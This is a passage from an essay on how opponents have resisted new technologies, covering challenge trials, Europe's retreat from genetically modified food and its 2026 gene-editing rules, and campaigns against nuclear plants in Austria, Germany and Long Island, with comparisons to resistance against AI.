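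Vaccine challenge trials are a clearer example, because researchers know how to run them. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they infect volunteers on purpose, which takes fewer people and less time. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that allowing such trials early in the COVID-19 pandemic would have brought vaccine licences forward by one to eight months. That would have saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life.

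AI Impacts attributes the delay to the incentives of the committees that approve medical research. People blame a committee if it allows a trial and a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames it if it refuses and thousands die waiting for a vaccine. British researchers didn't infect volunteers with the virus until about a year after the pandemic began, when several countries were already vaccinating people.

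Restraint over human challenge trials has since loosened. *Human challenge trials have never been more popular* (2025), a leading article published in December, argued that there was a strong case for running more of them. As with the threshing machine, a technology that people held back when it mattered most may still become common.

A small number of people could block geoengineering and challenge trials by refusing something the work needed, such as a research grant or an ethics approval. No product existed yet, so opponents did not have to persuade millions of consumers to give up something they enjoyed. The Luddites had no such veto, and the machines they fought were already running and making money.

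### Technologies that would have failed anyway

Sceptics can reply that many supposedly restrained technologies were simply bad ideas. Several governments investigated nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in early 20th-century America because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. But the batteries of the time also gave electric cars a short range, which made them less practical for touring.

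This reply can change the numbers considerably. Suppose six of the ten stopped technologies in the earlier example would have failed without opposition. That leaves 14 workable technologies, of which ten spread, so resistance failed in 71% of cases. This is well above 50% but still below the 83% estimated from memory.

Maas accepts that cost or doubts about feasibility explain some of his cases. He attributes the rest to other causes, including political infighting, diplomatic bargaining and, in a few cases, real concern about risk, treaties or public pressure. A cancelled project is also easy to call unviable, because nobody will spend the money that might have made it work. Opposition can itself make a technology unviable by adding years of delay and legal costs.

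A fair test would depend on what the people in charge believed when they cancelled the project and whether anyone later made the technology work. Challenge trials pass because researchers have run them. Teller's giant bomb is harder to classify because it is unclear what anyone would have used it for, even if it had worked.

Given these corrections, "resistance usually fails" is a reasonable summary of cases in which workers try to keep a profitable machine out of a competitive industry permanently. It is much less reliable for technologies that still need someone's permission, and it doesn't account for opponents who wanted only a delay or better terms.

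### Whether AI's opponents have more power

The workers most exposed to AI include artists, writers, lawyers, doctors and accountants, who fear that it will make their training worthless, as the croppers among the Luddites feared machines would. But professionals are a much larger share of the population than they used to be, and Transformer notes that they have an outsized influence on politics and the media. Many legislators today are lawyers, whereas the croppers were poorly represented in the Parliament that made machine-breaking a capital crime.

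Transformer still predicts that the professionals will lose. It argues that if AI leaves law firms with less work for junior lawyers, law students will be upset, but everyone else will pay lower legal fees. This repeats the argument about cheap cloth, but it is weaker here because the law often decides who may give legal advice or prescribe a drug. Customers could always buy machine-finished cloth, but patients cannot choose a cheaper artificial doctor if only a human may sign the prescription. Professionals who control such rules have a way to block AI that the croppers lacked.

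But they may not agree on how to use it. The partners who own a law firm can profit by replacing junior lawyers with software, and partners have more influence over the profession than juniors do. A profession could therefore protect its senior members' right to sign documents while letting AI do most of the work that used to train new members.

Displaced professionals may also have fewer other jobs open to them than the farm labourers who lived near manufacturing towns. A reader commenting on the Transformer article argues that AI could automate the sectors that would once have hired displaced workers, making Engels' Pause permanent. Nobody knows whether that will happen, but it would give people more reason to resist than most earlier machines did. The Transformer article concludes that the more labour a technology promises to save, the more likely it is to face serious barriers.

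Maas was cautious about applying his examples to AI. Technologies were easier to restrain in the past when they took a long time to develop and made no profit along the way, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. In 2022 he thought all three conditions were weak or absent for AI. Public dislike has since grown in the United States, but AI companies now earn billions of dollars from products already in use. In that respect, opponents of AI are closer to the croppers than to the critics of geoengineering, who could act before there was a product to sell.

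Professionals will probably need allies, and their past indifference to other workers may make allies harder to find. According to Transformer, many of the graduates who now object to AI barely cared when supermarkets installed self-checkout machines or factories automated their production lines. Similarly, most unskilled workers of the 1810s, whose lives had long been hard, did not join the croppers.

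## How European shoppers and retailers kept out genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food was already on sale in Europe when its opponents drove it out of the shops. Scientists make GM plants by adding or altering genes in a laboratory. Most GM crops either tolerate a weedkiller or produce a protein that kills insects. Farmers in the Americas adopted them quickly, so European campaigners, like the Luddites, were fighting a technology that was already in use and profitable. They did much better than the Luddites, mainly because supermarkets gave in to them.

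### Where the crops spread and where they did not

GM crops covered 1.7 million hectares worldwide in 1996, 39.9 million in 1999 and 185.1 million in 2016, an area about five times the size of Germany. These figures come from *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018), a history meant for people developing other new foods. Twenty-six countries grew the crops in 2016, with 39% of the total area in the United States, 27% in Brazil and 13% in Argentina.

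More than 90% of American maize, upland cotton and soybeans now come from GM varieties, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in *Adoption of genetically engineered crops in the United States, 1996–2025*. Farmers adopted them quickly. The share of soybean land planted with weedkiller-tolerant seed rose from 17% in 1997 to 68% in 2001 and 96% in 2025, according to USDA's *Recent Trends in GE Adoption*.

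Farmers in the European Union (EU) hardly grew any genetically modified (GM) crops. *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual* (2012) reports that their only commercial GM crop in 2012 was an insect-resistant maize called MON810, grown on about 100,000 hectares, mainly in Spain, Portugal and the Czech Republic. That was about 0.06% of the world's GM cropland that year. The EU had approved a second crop, the Amflora potato, in 2010, but the potato soon left the market, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013.

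European opinion on GM food was mixed at the start. The table shows the share of people opposed to it in seven of the 16 countries that Mohorčich lists from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. Mohorčich gives two figures for Britain in 1999.

| Country | Opposed in 1996 | Opposed in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 69% | 70% |
| Greece | 51% | 81% |
| France | 46% | 65% |
| Germany | 44% | 51% |
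| Britain | 33% | 51–53% |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% |
| Spain | 20% | 30% |

Opposition rose in all 16 countries, in several by 20 points or more in three years. The social psychologist George Gaskell noticed that a surge in European press coverage had come first. The coverage was not reliably more negative than in American newspapers. He suggested that people worry more about a disputed technology the more they hear about it, whatever the tone. That fits the European figures, though editors may also have covered GM food more because readers were already becoming uneasy.

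### Why campaigners turned to supermarkets

The companies that made GM seed sold it to farmers, most of them in the Americas. A shopper in Leeds or Lyon bought nothing directly from either group and so could not boycott them. But the farmers sold their grain to traders, who sold it to food manufacturers, who sold their products to supermarkets. Each business depended on the next one to buy from it, so if supermarkets refused GM ingredients, the effect would reach every supplier back to the farmer and the seed company.

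The sociologist Rachel Schurman thinks a main reason the movement against genetically modified food succeeded is that European food retailers were easy to pressure. In *Fighting "Frankenfoods"*, Schurman (2004) points out that scholars of protest had paid close attention to the governments that movements confront but little to the industries. An industry's economics, organisation and culture can make it easy or hard to pressure. After two decades of mergers, a few large chains dominated European food retailing, so a handful of decisions could change what most people ate. The chains also competed fiercely, often over the quality of their food. In her later book with the political scientist William Munro, Schurman describes the supermarkets' position as "both very powerful and very vulnerable".

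Own brands made supermarkets even more vulnerable, because shoppers who distrusted any of the thousands of products sold under a supermarket's name would blame the supermarket rather than a separate manufacturer. Levidow and Bijman (2002) argue in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry* that the growth of own brands made retailers more responsive to their customers' worries.

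A supermarket could also have good reason to replace GM ingredients even if most of its customers did not care. Suppose a chain sells £10 billion of food a year at a gross profit margin of 25%, and replacing its GM ingredients would cost £10 million a year. If it keeps them and 1% of its customers leave, it loses £100 million in sales and £25 million in gross profit, which is £15 million more than the cost of switching. In general, switching pays when *s* × *m* is greater than *c*, where *s* is the share of sales that would be lost, *m* is the gross profit margin and *c* is the cost of switching as a share of sales. In this example, switching would pay even if the chain stood to lose only 0.5% of its sales.

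The calculation works because the other 99% have no reason to leave when a retailer removes GM ingredients. Levidow and Bijman found that most non-GM products cost shoppers nothing extra. In the 1810s, shoppers had supported the new textile machines by buying the cheaper cloth. Most European shoppers saw no such saving from GM soya, so those who objected to it met little resistance from those who didn't.

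### How the supermarkets gave way

GM soya first arrived in Europe in 1996, mixed into ordinary American shipments. *No Market for GM Labelled Food in Europe* (Holbach and Keenan, 2005), a survey of the industry by the campaign group Greenpeace, reports that food companies and their trade associations insisted at the time that nobody could avoid it any longer because it was already in the general supply. This claim of inevitability turned out to be wrong within about three years, because GM soya was unavoidable only as long as buyers accepted mixed shipments.

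The British frozen-food chain Iceland moved first. In *We really were doing it right on GM food*, the company dates its guarantee of a GM-free own-brand range to 1999 and calls itself the first food retailer to offer one. Its founder, Malcolm Walker, later wrote that other retailers were indifferent until they saw how strongly customers responded, and that every major British supermarket then followed. His account appears in *GM food was "foisted on consumers with no real understanding of the potential risks"*, published by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against the technology. Walker adds that caterers removed GM food from the British staff canteen of Monsanto, the American company that developed the soya. He had an obvious interest in presenting Iceland as a pioneer, but Mohorčich also describes its announcement as the start of a cascade.

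The cascade resembles Granovetter's threshold model, in which each actor waits for a certain number of others to go first. Each chain that switched made the rest look worse. It also made switching easier, because chains could share the work of finding suppliers. Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer in Britain, Carrefour in France, Migros in Switzerland and others formed a consortium to buy non-GM grain. Levidow and Bijman think the chains cooperated partly to avoid competing over whose food had the least GM content.

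By the end of 1999, all the British chains had promised to keep GM ingredients out of their own brands. Manufacturers followed, and Unilever announced in May 2000 that it had stopped using them in its European production. The Nation's *The Politics of Food* reports that a committee of the British Parliament warned that "there will be no market for GM food in this country" if companies kept withdrawing at that rate. The article also says American soya exports to Europe fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, though soya prices also dropped in those years, so the volume shipped fell less sharply.

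The policy then spread to countries where most people had no objection. Only a quarter of the Dutch opposed GM food in 1999, but midway through that year the two largest Dutch retailers asked their own-brand suppliers to label any GM ingredient, and most suppliers changed their recipes to avoid the label. French companies wholly or partly owned three of Spain's largest chains and brought their policy with them. Spanish retailers in general had adopted it by early 2000, when Spain grew more GM maize than any other European country. Shoppers in some countries rejected GM food, and companies that sold across borders found it simpler to use one recipe for everyone, so it is slightly misleading to say that Europeans rejected it.

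Holbach and Keenan found that 27 of Europe's 30 largest retailers had a non-GM policy by 2005, either throughout the EU or in their main market. These 27 accounted for about 42% of European food and drink sales. The policies covered only the retailers' own brands, and some companies had not fully carried them out. Even so, Greenpeace volunteers searching shops across the 25 member states in 2004 had found only 77 products with a GM label by mid-November.

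### What governments added

The EU had already approved the American soya, so the supermarkets were excluding food that was legal to sell. Meanwhile, governments stopped approving new crops. EU law required separate permission for each GM crop, and national authorities could object or ask for more data. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth concentrated on governments that already had doubts, such as Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg, and put their regulators in touch with scientists critical of GM crops. One activist told Schurman and Munro that the companies' applications were "really quite sketchy", which made them easy to criticise.

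By 1998 the requests for more information had brought the approval system to a halt. France had supported the technology as recently as 1997, but in 1999 it called for the EU to suspend all commercial approvals, and Britain also retreated. Governments approved nothing new for about six years, although no law declared a moratorium.

The freeze ended in 2004, after strict labelling rules had taken effect. Earlier rules had required a label only if a test could find GM material in the finished food. The new ones applied to any ingredient made from a GM crop, including highly refined oils in which no GM material was detectable, and exempted only accidental traces of up to 0.9%. Companies also had to keep records so that ingredients could be traced from one business to the next. The European Commission (2015), the EU's executive, says these rules are meant to give consumers information and freedom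 of choice. In practice shoppers had little choice, because supermarkets preferred changing recipes to printing the label.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Three years later, a WTO panel ruled that Europe's freeze on approvals had caused undue delay and that several countries' own bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it could not require supermarkets to stock it. Approvals remained slow. Cohen (2007), in *Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report*, counted nine since 1998, with more than 35 applications waiting.

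National governments could not agree on these applications. According to a European Commission (2020) paper on the economic effects of GM crops, no GM product had ever won the weighted majority of member states needed for approval. Since there was no such majority against them either, the Commission authorised them itself. In January 2015, AgroPages' *USDA report* (2015) described a political agreement to let each country ban the growing of GM crops. A directive that year made this law, so governments could ban farmers from growing an approved crop without having to show that it was dangerous. France, Germany and Italy were among those that introduced bans. The directive did not apply to imports.

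### What Europeans and Americans ate anyway

In the year to June 2025, the EU imported 20.1 million tonnes of soybean meal and 14.5 million tonnes of whole soybeans, mainly from the United States and Brazil, according to eFeedLink (2025). Together, that is about 77 kilograms per EU resident. Much of it feeds pigs, poultry and cattle, and most American soybeans are GM. Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), an extract from a USDA report published on a website that favours biotechnology, says that European livestock farmers will still need these imports despite efforts to grow more protein crops at home.

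GM crops remained in animal feed because the conditions that had helped campaigners keep them out of food were missing. Feed uses far more soya and maize than food does, so keeping GM and non-GM supplies apart is harder and more expensive. Shoppers also have no label to react to, because the 2004 rules require one on GM feed but not on the meat, milk or eggs of the animals that eat it. People who avoid GM food may therefore still eat pork from pigs raised on GM soya. Some supermarkets promised meat from animals raised on non-GM feed, but others doubted that they could find enough.

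Americans ate GM ingredients directly. By 2006 almost 90% of the US soya crop and 60% of the maize crop were GM. Mohorčich notes that processed foods containing maize syrup, maize oil and rapeseed oil had made these crops part of nearly everyone's daily diet. Federal rules did not require a label until 2022, so eating these foods did not show that people approved of them, just as seeing an AI summary above search results does not show that people approve of it.

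In US polls, however, most Americans favoured GM food. Support had been as high as 73% in 1995. In 1999, 51% said they would be more likely to buy food from a crop modified to resist insects, and 27% said less likely. But the question was hypothetical, and most respondents had probably never noticed a GM product in a shop, so their answers don't show how they would have reacted to labels in 1999.

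Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, find that similar campaigns effectively closed the British market but made a negligible difference in the United States. They attribute this to how each country's food industry was organised and to the culture in which it operated. In the United States, grain handlers and food processors were more concentrated than retailers, so supermarkets were less exposed to pressure and less able to pass it on.

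Two countries are too few to prove this, since American consumers were also less worried to begin with. But American campaigners did win where the theory predicts they would. GM potatoes disappeared after restaurant and catering chains told farmers they feared campaigns about their French fries. Gerber, Heinz and Frito-Lay, which sell well-known brands directly to families, dropped GM ingredients in 1999. GM maize and soya survived mostly as animal feed and as anonymous ingredients in other products.

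Companies may even give way before any consumer complains. China was the first country to grow a GM crop commercially, a virus-resistant tobacco, in 1992. It withdrew the plant between 1995 and 1997 because tobacco buyers, especially American cigarette makers, worried that smokers would reject it.

The area planted with GM crops grew despite the European campaign. By 2016 it was more than four times as large as in 1999, when Deutsche Bank published a report on genetically modified organisms entitled "GMOs are dead". But the industry became less ambitious. In the late 1990s, some of the largest companies invested less in agriculture, concentrated on a few crops or sold their farming divisions, according to the publisher's description of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*. As of 2018, American farmers were not growing GM wheat or rice. Some farmers outside Europe avoided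 GM seed because they feared losing European customers.

### Why Europeans objected

Many accounts start with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. People trusted official assurances about food much less after that. This probably made them readier to believe the warnings about GM food that they heard over the next three years, but BSE cannot have been enough by itself. In the summer of 1996, British shoppers were buying tomato paste that Zeneca had made from GM tomatoes. The cans were labelled as GM, and Mohorčich reports that they outsold every competitor.

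The tomato paste supports another explanation, that GM crops offered shoppers nothing. Weedkiller-tolerant soya saved farmers trouble and money, but it did not taste better, and any saving was too small to notice in the price of a biscuit. Zeneca's paste was cheaper than comparable products, and the company had courted journalists and advertised it as a taste of the future. It attracted no public criticism, even after Monsanto's soya did. Sainsbury's nevertheless withdrew it in 1999, when it removed GM ingredients from all its own-brand products.

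A visible benefit won customers for one product, but the supermarket still dropped it when it decided to exclude all GM food. The lack of a benefit from GM soya also does not explain why Europeans objected and Americans did not, because Americans gained no more from it. It does help to explain why European supermarkets could drop GM food so easily.

Distrust of Monsanto and other American companies accounts for some of the difference. They had shipped GM soya unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya, which made it look as if they were forcing it on people. European retailers also came to see them as arrogant and more trouble than they were worth. Monsanto needed to sell to the food industry, but the retailers could act on that opinion because non-GM soya was available elsewhere.

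The European campaign against GM crops came mainly from environmental and consumer groups. American critics have often suspected that Europe was protecting its farmers from foreign competition, but delaying GM crops would have been an odd way to do that. Europe's livestock farmers depended on the imported feed, and *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* lists large-scale farming among the supporters of GM crops, along with chemical companies and research institutes. Protectionism may explain why some governments were in no hurry to end the freeze, but it does not explain why a British frozen-food chain removed GM food from its shelves.

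### Whether the rejection ignored the science

Supporters of GM crops object that Europeans rejected a safe product because of a scare. They have the better evidence on whether approved crops are safe to eat. The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU, has repeatedly found particular GM crops as safe as their conventional counterparts. The European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025) reports that it reached the same conclusion for four crops authorised or renewed in December 2025. Millions of Americans have eaten GM ingredients since the 1990s, but without labels or a comparison group, a small or slow effect could have gone unnoticed.

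The objection is weaker when applied to shoppers. They do not need proof of danger to refuse a product, especially when the alternative costs the same. Many opponents also cared about questions that feeding studies cannot settle, such as whether companies should own patents on living things, whether farmers would have to buy new seed every year, and whether anyone had asked the public. One of the movement's first political victories came in 1995, when the European Parliament rejected a law on biotechnology patents by 240 votes to 188, though it passed an amended version two years later.

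Juma, whose history of resisted technologies includes GM crops, warns in The Conversation that scientific evidence can intensify opposition if it does not address the loss that people fear. He thinks much of the hostility to these crops in Africa comes from people feeling excluded from a technology that others developed without local input.

British shoppers lost nothing by avoiding GM soya, but farmers elsewhere may have gone without seeds that would have helped them. Mohorčich describes poor countries that depended on farm exports and feared losing European customers if their crops seemed contaminated. Others concluded that if Europe thought GM food unsafe, something must be wrong with it.

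The opponents' success may also have strengthened the large companies that many of them disliked. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) estimates that meeting the EU's rules for one GM product often costs several tens of millions of euros. Small seed companies and public laboratories can rarely pay that much, so the crops that reach the market tend to come from multinationals.

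### Gene-edited crops in 2026

Gene editing has reopened the argument over genetically modified food. It lets scientists make a small change at a chosen point in a plant's own DNA, often without leaving any foreign genes behind. Regnault-Roger and colleagues report that five countries had approved about ten gene-edited plant varieties for sale, including a Japanese tomato meant to help control blood pressure. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants came under the existing GMO law.

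The EU has now relaxed that position. According to the European Commission, it adopted a new regulation on 17 June 2026, which entered into force on 16 July but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, the old rules cover gene-edited plants. The regulation divides these plants into two categories. The first is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once regulators have verified that a plant meets this description, they will treat it like an ordinary plant. Plants with more extensive changes go into the second category and stay under the GMO rules, which require a risk assessment and an authorisation for each.

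Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides could never qualify for the first category, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. These two traits made GM crops profitable in the Americas. The EU has therefore accepted a newer technology while still excluding most of what people opposed in the 1990s.

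Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to review the regulation, and a German association of organic plant breeders has brought a separate case with others, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. England, which is outside the EU, has its own gene-editing rules, and a legal challenge that could force changes to them was due back in the High Court in November 2026, according to Case (2026), in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*.

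The new law does not show that the public has changed its mind. In its report of around 2021, USDA still described European attitudes to genetically engineered products as mostly negative, and several large supermarkets were then advertising that they sold only non-GM food. Most shoppers may never have to decide about gene-edited food, because the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* says plants in the first category and products made from them will be exempt from GMO law. The exemption covers the labelling rules that made supermarkets change their recipes.

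Supermarkets could still refuse such plants but would find them harder to identify. Regnault-Roger and colleagues say that standard tests generally cannot distinguish most of these edits from natural mutations. A chain that wanted to keep the plants out would have to rely on its suppliers' records, as some chains did in the late 1990s for oils made from GM soya.

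## How opponents stopped nuclear power plants

Opponents of nuclear power had to stop the power plants themselves, because consumers could not avoid nuclear electricity the way European shoppers could avoid genetically modified food, by buying other products. Nuclear electricity reaches homes through the same wires as electricity from coal or gas. In several countries the opponents succeeded, although governments and utilities had expected nuclear power to dominate.

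In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission planned a thousand nuclear plants by 2000, according to Faster, Please!'s *The axis of US decline*. By the late 2010s the country had 99 working reactors. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Mass occupation of proposed Wyhl nuclear power plant site in Germany, 1974-1977* reports that West German planners expected electricity demand to grow by 7% a year, which would double it about every ten years. A large building programme therefore looked unavoidable, and officials planned eight nuclear plants by 1990.

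### Austria votes against a finished plant

Austria's energy plan included three nuclear plants, and the government approved the first, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, in 1969. *Nuclear Power Plants in Austria*, a page by hdgö, the country's museum of contemporary history, dates the real debate about the dangers to 1976. Until then the two big parties, the Social Democrats and the conservative People's Party, agreed on nuclear power, as did the unions and employers. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, a study of how Austria turned against the technology, reports that in the early 1970s more than half of the people in the region favoured the plant and over 30% did not mind either way.

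Opposition grew strongest far from Zwentendorf. In Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost province, about 20,000 people demonstrated against a plant the Swiss planned just across the border, and the main regional newspaper supported them. Near Linz, opponents kept arguing against a second Austrian plant until the government shelved it.

In 1976 the government held public debates around the country to win people over, assuming that they objected because they knew too little. Opponents filled the halls, so the experts faced loud critics instead of undecided citizens, with the national press watching. The debates gave scattered local groups a reason to organise together.

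By 1978 the People's Party saw the Zwentendorf plant as an election issue. It still supported nuclear power in principle but now said the safety questions were unresolved. The Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, did not want his party to be solely responsible for opening the plant, so he called a referendum. He then hinted that he might resign if he lost. hdgö's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant* reports that this made members of the People's Party campaign harder against the plant.

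On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted no on a turnout of 64.1%, although polls had pointed to a clear yes. In Vorarlberg 84.4% voted no, while in Vienna 55.4% voted yes. Support generally rose with distance from the nearest nuclear site, at home or abroad.

Bayer thinks the People's Party decided the result by not urging its many pro-nuclear supporters to vote. In its strongholds, a lot of them stayed at home. The margin was one percentage point, so almost any influence could have been decisive, including the protesters' own campaign. But the protesters could not have forced a referendum while the two parties still agreed.

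Parliament banned nuclear power that December, and the owners mothballed the plant. Over the next few years public opinion moved towards opening it. The experiments on rationalization suggest opinion should have moved against it, since people usually object less to a decision once it is settled. Austrians may not have regarded this one as settled, because politicians kept discussing a second referendum, and the Social Democrats tried to start one in March 1985 but failed. The owners agreed to wind up the company that month. They had spent 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, according to NPP Zwentendorf, the plant's website.

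A year later a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union and spread radioactive material across Europe. Bayer argues that opposition to nuclear power became a national consensus only after this accident, although Austrians now trace that consensus back to 1978. Austria's constitution now forbids putting a nuclear plant into operation, according to hdgö's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*.

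### How a village protest reached the German government

Wyhl is a village on the German bank of the Rhine. The four reactors officials wanted to build there would have formed the largest nuclear station in the world at the time, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Environmentalists Protest the Construction of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl (1975)*. On 18 February 1975, about 300 local people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto the site and stopped work within an hour.

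The people who occupied the nuclear plant site at Wyhl had been preparing for years, according to the historian Stephen Milder on the Environment & Society Portal. Activists along the upper Rhine had already occupied a reactor site in Switzerland and the site of a lead plant in France. Winegrowers feared for their vineyards, and scientists from nearby Freiburg supplied technical arguments. Many of the occupiers were conservatives who resented officials' high-handed treatment of them. The crowd at Wyhl eventually reached 28,000, and the builders never finished the plant.

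Visitors came to Wyhl from all over western Europe and went home hoping to copy what they had seen. Those who tried at Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany failed. They had not spent years building local alliances, and the police had learned from Wyhl, so the attempted occupations turned into pitched battles. Even so, the publicity made nuclear power a national issue.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 200,000 Germans then marched in Hannover and Bonn, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021). In 1980 the anti-nuclear movement helped found the Green Party. The party gave opponents a way to influence every reactor in the country without occupying any of them. The Greens entered the national government in 1998 with the Social Democrats. In 2000 the coalition and the utilities agreed to limit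 each plant's life to 32 years, and a 2002 law banned new plants.

Angela Merkel's conservatives had promised to undo the agreement, and in 2010 her government let the plants run for another eight or 14 years. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and took the seven oldest reactors out of service. Her party was about to face an election in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, where it had governed for 58 years. The party still lost power to the Greens. In June more than 80% of the national parliament voted to close every plant by 2022.

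After Russia cut gas supplies, the chancellor let the last three reactors run a few months longer, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. They closed on 15 April 2023, 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of Germany's electricity in the 1990s.

Accidents did not create these movements. The farmers occupied Wyhl four years before Three Mile Island, and Austria held its referendum nearly five months before it. But an accident could force politicians to settle a long-running argument within days. The speed of the response had little to do with the number of deaths. AI Impacts notes that Japan's government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima. Italy had closed its four plants after Chernobyl, and 94% of its voters rejected a plan for new ones a few months after Fukushima.

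### Why France kept building

The first mass protest against a reactor on the upper Rhine took place in 1971 at Fessenheim, on the French side of the river, but France built the plant anyway. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced a huge nuclear programme without public or parliamentary debate. Nuclear power now supplies about 70% of French electricity.

People on both banks of the Rhine had similar fears, and some of them protested together, so public anxiety cannot explain the whole difference between the two countries. France had little oil or coal of its own, while Germany had plenty of coal. This fits Barnett and colleagues' argument that societies give up a technology only when they have a substitute. France also left decisions to its central government and a state-owned utility, which gave opponents few opportunities to block a plant.

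But a closed political system does not guarantee that a plant will open. Bayer considers Austria's system closed as well, because two parties and their allied interest groups controlled nearly every decision. Opponents won there because the parties disagreed. Protest seems to have worked where opponents could use a veto point or where leaders were divided.

### A finished plant on Long Island

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) proposed a nuclear plant in April 1965 and expected it to cost $65 million to $75 million. It chose a site at Shoreham, on Long Island's north shore east of New York City. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) lists the company's later estimates.

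| Year of estimate | Size in megawatts | Cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 540 | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969 | 820 | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | 820 | $560 million | 1977 |

LILCO finished major construction in 1983, and the final cost was $5.6 billion.

The company still needed an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. The NRC would not grant one without a tested plan for evacuating the area, and local officials normally took part in such tests. In 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, which includes Shoreham, voted 15–1 that the county could not be safely evacuated, according to Newsday. The county then refused to help with any plan.

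Federal officials scheduled a test for February 1986 in which their own staff would stand in for the missing local officials. The county responded by making it a crime to play an official in such a test. In the memo *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, Roberts (1986), a White House lawyer who later became Chief Justice, advised that the government could sue to block enforcement of this law. Officials had worried about a letter in which President Reagan assured a local congressman that his administration did not favour overriding local objections to an evacuation plan. Roberts replied that the county was resisting every possible plan rather than objecting to a particular one. The test went ahead, and federal officials approved LILCO's plan without the county.

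LILCO's backup diesel generators had also failed a test in 1983. In 1985 the company ran the reactor at low power because managers thought a full licence was likely and further delay would cost more. The run contaminated the equipment with radioactivity. A few weeks later a hurricane cut off electricity across the island, and customers were furious at how LILCO handled the outage. The Chernobyl disaster followed in April 1986. That July the state legislature created a public authority with the power to take over LILCO and dismantle Shoreham.

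The NRC dropped its requirement for local participation in October 1987, so the county could no longer count on blocking the licence. State officials stepped up their efforts to close the plant. In May 1988 LILCO agreed to give it up for $1, and the state promised the company rate increases of 5% a year for three years. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* called it the first completed American nuclear plant to be abandoned before it opened. The NRC licensed Shoreham in April 1989, as many people had assumed it would once the plant was complete, whatever local governments thought. By then LILCO had agreed never to operate it.

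The county never won a final legal victory over the evacuation plan, but it delayed the plant for several years, while the company's debts grew and its support collapsed. Customers then paid for most of a plant that never supplied them with electricity. In 1994 Shoreham added $424 to the average Long Island household's electricity bills, almost a third of the total.

### How delay raises the cost

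A utility borrows to build a plant and earns nothing from it until it opens. Every extra year of construction therefore adds interest. Suppose the work costs *C* dollars and takes *T* years, the company pays an equal share at the end of each year, and lenders charge interest at a rate *r*. The first payment gathers interest for *T* − 1 years and the last gathers none. Adding them up gives the bill at completion:

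(*C*/*T*) × ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1) / *r*

At a 10% interest rate, a plant that requires $4 billion of work costs about $5.1 billion if it takes six years to build and about $7.1 billion if it takes 12. The delay adds about $2 billion even if the builders do the same work, and interest rises from 22% of the total cost to 44%.

Shoreham provides a rough check on the formula. LILCO received the plant's construction permit in 1973 and finished major construction ten years later. At a 10% interest rate, the formula predicts that interest would make up 37% of the total cost. LILCO's interest charges came to $2 billion, or nearly 36%. The match is partly luck, since the company did not spend evenly or borrow at a single rate.

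Delay is most expensive once a plant is finished, because the owner then owes interest on the whole bill. At 10% interest on $7.1 billion, one more year costs over $700 million. The dispute over evacuation hurt LILCO badly because it came after the company had borrowed most of the money. Delay also leaves more time for something else to go wrong. If Shoreham had opened in 1977, as LILCO planned in 1973, it would have run for about two years before Three Mile Island.

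Opponents can therefore defeat a project without winning the argument about its safety. But the effect of delay depends heavily on the interest rate. At 3%, doubling the construction time from six to 12 years adds only about $0.4 billion to the cost of the same $4 billion plant. A government that lends to a utility at low interest or guarantees its debts can make the utility's projects much harder to stop by delay.

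### Whether protest or cost ended the American building programme

Many people who worry about a backlash against AI cite nuclear power as a warning. The United States almost stopped building nuclear plants. By 2024, American utilities had completed only two of the reactors they had started since 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. But the antinuclear movement of the 1970s never won a national ban, and nuclear power still supplies about a fifth of the country's electricity, so Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* exaggerates when it claims that the movement "effectively destroyed" civilian nuclear power in the United States.

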